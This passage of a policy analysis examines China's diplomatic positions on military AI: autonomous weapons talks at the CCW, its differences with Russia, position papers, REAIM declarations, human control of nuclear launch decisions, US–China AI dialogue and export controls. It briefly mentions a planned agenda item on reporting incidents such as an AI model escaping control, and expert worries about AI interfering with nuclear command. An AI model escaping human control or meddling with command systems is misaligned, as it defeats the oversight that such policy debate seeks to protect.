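The Review Conference opened on November 16 and ended on November 21, a day later than planned. The parties agreed to develop international rules and gave the experts two years to draft them, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Austria had asked for more, but the agreement left open the possibility of a binding treaty, which the United States opposed.

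CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames the weak result on opposition from big arms-producing nations "like the US and Russia". Its description of the dispute doesn't name China, which is also a big arms producer. It is unclear what China argued for at the conference, but it must at least have accepted the outcome, because a single objection would have prevented it. The result was the kind of "mutually acceptable mandate" China had requested in September, and it put off the question of a binding instrument, which China says it supports.

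### How China differs from Russia

China and Russia agree about the forum and the word "lethal", and they disagree about whether the world needs new law.

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| New law | Supports a binding instrument when conditions are "mature" | Sees no convincing case for new bans or restrictions |
| Definition | Wants to keep "lethal" and settle the definition first | Wants to cover only attacks that cause death |
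| Human control | Says people must always be able to suspend an acceptable weapon | Supports human control but would let each state choose its form |
| Forum | Prefers the CCW | Prefers the CCW and calls other forums counterproductive |
| Votes | Abstained in 2023 and 2025 | Voted against in 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| Procedure | Helps pay for delegates to attend | Sets conditions on the participation of observers |

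Russia told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm in war and that existing humanitarian law fully covers them. In 2016, China doubted that such weapons could distinguish civilians from soldiers. It has since become more interested in protecting the "acceptable" ones, but it still says some autonomous weapons should be banned.

China and Russia are closer on human control than they appear. China asks for the ability to suspend a weapon, a safeguard Russia leaves to each government. But China would let each country write its own rules for acceptable weapons. Without an international body to check those rules, China's requirement and Russia's recommendation could lead to much the same practice.

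China and Russia differ more in how they use procedure. Russia would approve the rules for the CCW's 2024 annual meeting only if the parties restricted observers, and the meeting had to take place informally, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. At the United Nations session of March 2026, Russia set a milder condition, saying its approval would lapse if non-governmental organizations made accusations against states. It repeated this condition in August and at the preparatory committee.

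China did not speak in support of Russia on any of those three occasions in 2026, but neither China nor any other delegation challenged Russia from the floor. China helped fund a programme that brought nine delegates to the March session and ten to the August session. In den Bosch hoped that their countries would join the CCW. The programme is consistent with China's wish for more countries to join the convention, and it is an inexpensive way for China to show goodwill.

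### Does China want a treaty?

On one reading, China cautiously supports a legal instrument. It has repeatedly proposed some form of one since 2018, and it has abstained where Russia voted no. Its mild request in September may have been realistic. Reuters (2026) had reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding instruments, and either of them could have vetoed a negotiating mandate. On this view, a vague mandate that kept both countries in the talks was the best result available.

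The less generous reading is that China gains from other countries' obstruction. While the United States and Russia block a treaty, China can say it supports one without accepting limits on its own forces. It also avoids a fight over its narrow ban, which most supporters of the GGE's draft would probably find too weak. China's preferred forum gives the two opponents a veto, and its formula lets it postpone a decision even when they compromise. The GGE's agreement on a characterization was a small test of that formula, and China did not then declare that the conditions were mature.

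China could reply that the GGE described its characterization as a working one that later talks could change, and that states still disagree about which weapons to prohibit. China had asked for agreement on both. But most of the states that wanted to negotiate thought they could settle such questions during the negotiations, and China has not explained why they couldn't.

The two readings are compatible. China would probably accept a treaty built around its own narrow ban, but it seems unwilling to work hard for a broader one. Nobody outside the closed meetings can say whether it also encouraged the American and Russian cuts. The new mandate should make China's position easier to judge, because if the experts produce a text within two years, China will have to say whether it wants that text to be binding.

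## What does China ask for on military AI beyond autonomous weapons?

China asks major powers not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. It also wants human control of weapons, stricter rules for riskier systems, and an end to barriers to technology access. China has repeated these demands since 2021 but has attached few commitments that outsiders could check. It endorsed the document from the first REAIM summit but not those from the next two. In 2024, it agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

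### The 2021 position paper

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's demands in the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which China submitted to the CCW that December. The paper covers all military AI under eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation. Nearly every demand is about what "countries" should do, and China made no separate promise about its own forces.

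The demand that countries "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" is mainly an appeal to the United States. Sun accused Washington of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" in the First Committee in October 2026, according to China Daily. China did not explain how to tell an absolute advantage from an ordinary one, and it accepted in the 2021 paper that countries will develop advanced weapons for "legitimate defense", so no inspector could test compliance. The demand is also easy to make for a country that thinks a rival is ahead. Still, the worry behind it is reasonable. If one nuclear power believed AI would let it win quickly, its rival might feel pressure to strike early, and the paper links the race for advantage to miscalculation and escalation.

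Human control is easier to test. The paper requires it for "relevant weapon systems" and asks countries to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. In principle, an inspector could test this by launching a weapon and ordering it to stop. But China proposed no inspections and didn't define which systems are "relevant". The paper also asks countries to train operators, set up ways to hold people accountable, and treat humans as ultimately responsible. Armed forces could show that they do these things by publishing their rules.

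China also wants "tiered and categorized regulation", in which riskier uses of AI face stricter rules. Software that schedules truck repairs, for example, would presumably need less scrutiny than software that recommends targets. The 2021 paper doesn't list the categories or the checks each one requires, but the proposal could become a testable commitment if governments published theirs.

The last major demand is for countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology and stop "overstretching the notion of national security". It is aimed at American export controls and similar measures, and China still makes it. When a reporter asked in November 2026 about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng,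 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

China said in the 2021 paper that "the military use of AI data should be restricted." This demand would have hampered any modern military, because targeting software depends on large amounts of data. China didn't repeat it in its 2025 submission to the UN or in the military AI section of its 2025 white paper.

### What later texts added

China's next two documents added little about weapons. Its November 2022 paper on AI ethics was about AI in general. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 covered far more than military AI, but it did ask all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with it.

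The Chinese Foreign Ministry's April 2025 submission, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, is more practical. In it, China proposed a system for testing and assessing AI based on risk. China also asked for "agile governance", meaning rules that can respond quickly as the technology changes. But countries would write their own laws "based on their national conditions". China proposes the same approach for acceptable autonomous weapons.

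China organized the submission around a "people-centered approach", which includes human responsibility, human control, and respect for human dignity and rights. The submission no longer includes the requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, and neither does the military AI section of the November 2025 white paper. China kept that requirement for acceptable autonomous weapons in its 2022 working paper, so it may have left it out of the broader texts only to keep them short. Without it, though, "human control" is so vague that a government could claim a commander who approves an operation in the morning controls every weapon used in it that day.

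In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office promises that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it says that China is bringing AI into its forces according to global military trends and its own security needs. The promise is nearly impossible to break because China can describe any new weapon as a response to those needs. The white paper also repeats an idea that goes back to Mao Zedong, that people rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war.

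China accepts that armed forces will use AI. Shen said at the UN's informal exchanges in June 2026 that military AI had become an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University. At the A Coruña summit, Li said that China would develop military AI while maintaining "policy transparency", and that it was already using the technology in peacekeeping and humanitarian work. Policy transparency probably means explaining intentions rather than disclosing capabilities. The white paper takes that view of nuclear weapons, calling transparency about "intentions and policies" the most useful kind.

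Sun's four principles of October 2026 are mostly the older demands under shorter names. "Differentiated regulation" is the tiered regulation of 2021, and "inclusive consultation" is the call for talks open to all countries, preferably at the UN. "Responsible use" covers the appeal against absolute advantage and arms races. The fourth principle, human control, again has no definition in China Daily's account.

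### What China joined and refused

| Document | Year | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | 2023 | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration on military AI | 2023 | Not endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | 2024 | Not endorsed |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI | 2024 | Submitted its views in 2025 |
| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command | 2025 | Vote unconfirmed |
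| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | 2026 | Not signed |

The Hague call to action was short and general, and both China and the United States supported it. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and included a passage on keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China. Geopolitechs reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 A Coruña summit signed the declaration, and that neither China nor the United States did.

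Geopolitechs summarizes an unofficial explanation of China's refusal from Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run newspaper Beijing Daily. Jin thought that principles such as "responsible use" were too vague and that the declaration did nothing to offset the lead of countries that had started early. Jin also thought the declaration might lock in Western dominance, and wrote that China needed room to develop and deploy its own military AI while it caught up.

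The objection to vagueness is weak, because China's own texts ask countries to be "prudent and responsible" without defining either word. The wish for room to develop is more convincing, because it would explain why China could accept the general text of 2023 but became more cautious as the documents grew more detailed. It explains less well why China would avoid non-binding documents. Jin argues that both China and the United States saw little value in signing a text without practical force. Rules on military AI are also hard to verify, so a country that followed them would worry that its rivals were cheating.

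The US Political Declaration is a set of voluntary commitments that Washington first announced at the Hague summit. It includes legal reviews, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China asks for much the same things, so the content probably isn't why it hasn't joined. It may matter more that the United States wrote the text. In the white paper, China wrote that codes of conduct drawn up by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal norms. The objection is reasonable for an American text that other countries could only join, but it applies less well to a summit with 85 participants.

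China has been more willing to take part at the UN, where it does not have to sign a text that other countries wrote. In April 2025 it submitted its views in response to the General Assembly's request in resolution 79/239, and Shen spoke at the informal exchanges that followed in 2026. The exchanges haven't required China to accept any limits.

### Who decides on nuclear use?

In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In early May 2024 American officials publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The US–China talks in Geneva later that month ended without a joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology.

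On November 16, 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This is the clearest commitment China has made on a particular military use of AI.

The leaders' statement is also narrow, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier, called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. If AI software wrongly reported that missiles were approaching, and a leader trusted the report and ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision, but on the basis of the software's mistake.

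Some American and Chinese security experts worry that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation, leaving one government only minutes to work out whether the other had attacked. They urged both governments to prepare for such cases, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their dialogue is unofficial, but it helps inform official talks.

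China probably gave up little by making the commitment. Its white paper describes nuclear command as "highly centralized" and says that units strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, the party and state body that commands the armed forces. A leadership that guards its authority so closely has little reason to let software make a launch decision. But China also says it is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response, where AI could shape what the leaders see. The white paper's section on nuclear policy doesn't mention AI.

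The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have their own forum, usually called the P5 process. China coordinated it from August 2024 to August 2025. The Biden–Xi statement, issued during that period, contained a text that the other three powers might have adopted. The white paper's account of the forum mentions exchanges on nuclear policy and a shared glossary of nuclear terms, but no agreement on AI.

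China did not raise the subject in its main statements at the treaty's review conference in spring 2026 either. In *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2026), Sun called for a treaty or political statement in which the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sun also dismissed a proposal for multilateral talks on nuclear arms control and strategic stability as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal, saying "China has no interest in them." A more detailed statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), repeated the call for a no-first-use treaty and said that nuclear powers should choose their own transparency measures.

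A no-first-use promise would reduce one danger of AI, because a country that keeps it wouldn't launch on a prediction that an enemy is about to attack. It would offer less protection against a false report that an attack has already begun. China seems to address nuclear danger through doctrine and leave the technology inside command systems to each government.

### What did Xi and Trump agree on?

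According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced no major breakthroughs, but the two sides agreed to the AI dialogue, the channel for AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications. The Chinese account added that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this phrase echoes the 2024 statement, but it is much vaguer because it doesn't mention nuclear weapons or any other military use.

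Lonergan doesn't count the dialogue and the channel as arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI. They are closer to Cold War confidence-building measures, in which rivals voluntarily shared information to avoid starting a war by accident.

The two governments announced the dialogue in nearly the same words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text kept "AI". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

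The plans for the next meeting mostly concerned civilian AI. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics: how to classify AI risks, how to report incidents such as a model escaping control, and how to bring in other countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described similar American aims, including sharing test methods. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as set for that month.

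The Arms Control Department's part in this dialogue is unclear. When a reporter asked in October about the date of the first meeting, Mao Ning referred them to the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. This suggests that another part of the government was in charge.

Military AI came up again when Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, according to the Americans. Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. He also put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

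The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, reported for Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Perhaps the leaders discussed military decisions and China left this out, or perhaps Bessent read a military meaning into a general remark. China had no obvious reason to hide such an agreement, since its diplomats and defence ministry already publicly call for human control of weapons.

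Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement would not restrict much. A general who orders a major operation counts as a "human being involved", whatever the weapons do afterwards. An army could launch hundreds of drones that nobody can recall, like the radar hunter, without breaking the rule.

### Who gets access to the technology?

China's statements in the Security Council call for both military restraint and open access to technology. At the council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, its ambassador compared unregulated AI to a runaway horse. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Fu Cong asked countries in September 2026 to avoid an arms race, opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, and said that humans must always keep the power to make the final decision. Fu also criticized exclusive technology "circles" and promoted the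 World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, without suggesting a military role for it. China's other civilian initiatives have little to do with weapons. The 2024 General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, which China sponsored, covers only non-military AI, as does the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Shanghai Declaration is mainly about civilian governance. Separating civilian from military AI makes it easier for countries to cooperate, but it leaves out civilian AI that armies adopt.

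China's main UN initiative on access to technology is a General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses, which it first submitted in 2021. The resolution affirms that all countries have a right to the fullest possible exchange of technology, equipment and materials for peaceful purposes, and calls for the removal of "undue restrictions" on developing countries. Most Western countries opposed it in 2021. The Assembly adopted it again in 2022 and 2024, and Sun announced in October 2026 that China would resubmit it.

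China meanwhile restricts some of its own exports. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radars and lasers, along with some anti-drone equipment. It also forbade exporters to sell other civilian drones to buyers they knew would use them for military purposes. China revised the rules a year later, and in December 2024 it introduced a broader system of export controls for goods with both civilian and military uses.

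These controls do not contradict the resolution outright, because China defends a right to *peaceful* use and says it wants to keep civilian drones out of wars. But the United States defends its limits on advanced AI chips similarly, arguing that the chips could strengthen the PLA. China calls those limits an abuse of national security, but it has not offered a test for distinguishing legitimate controls from abusive ones.

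China could point out that a targeting laser has fewer peaceful uses than a computer chip, and that its drone rules formally apply to every buyer, while some American rules single out China. That defence is weaker for the sanctions China imposed in October 2024 on the American drone maker Skydio, after the company sold drones to Taiwan. The sanctions cut off Skydio's supply of Chinese batteries and forced it to ration them, even though its customer in Taiwan was the fire service.
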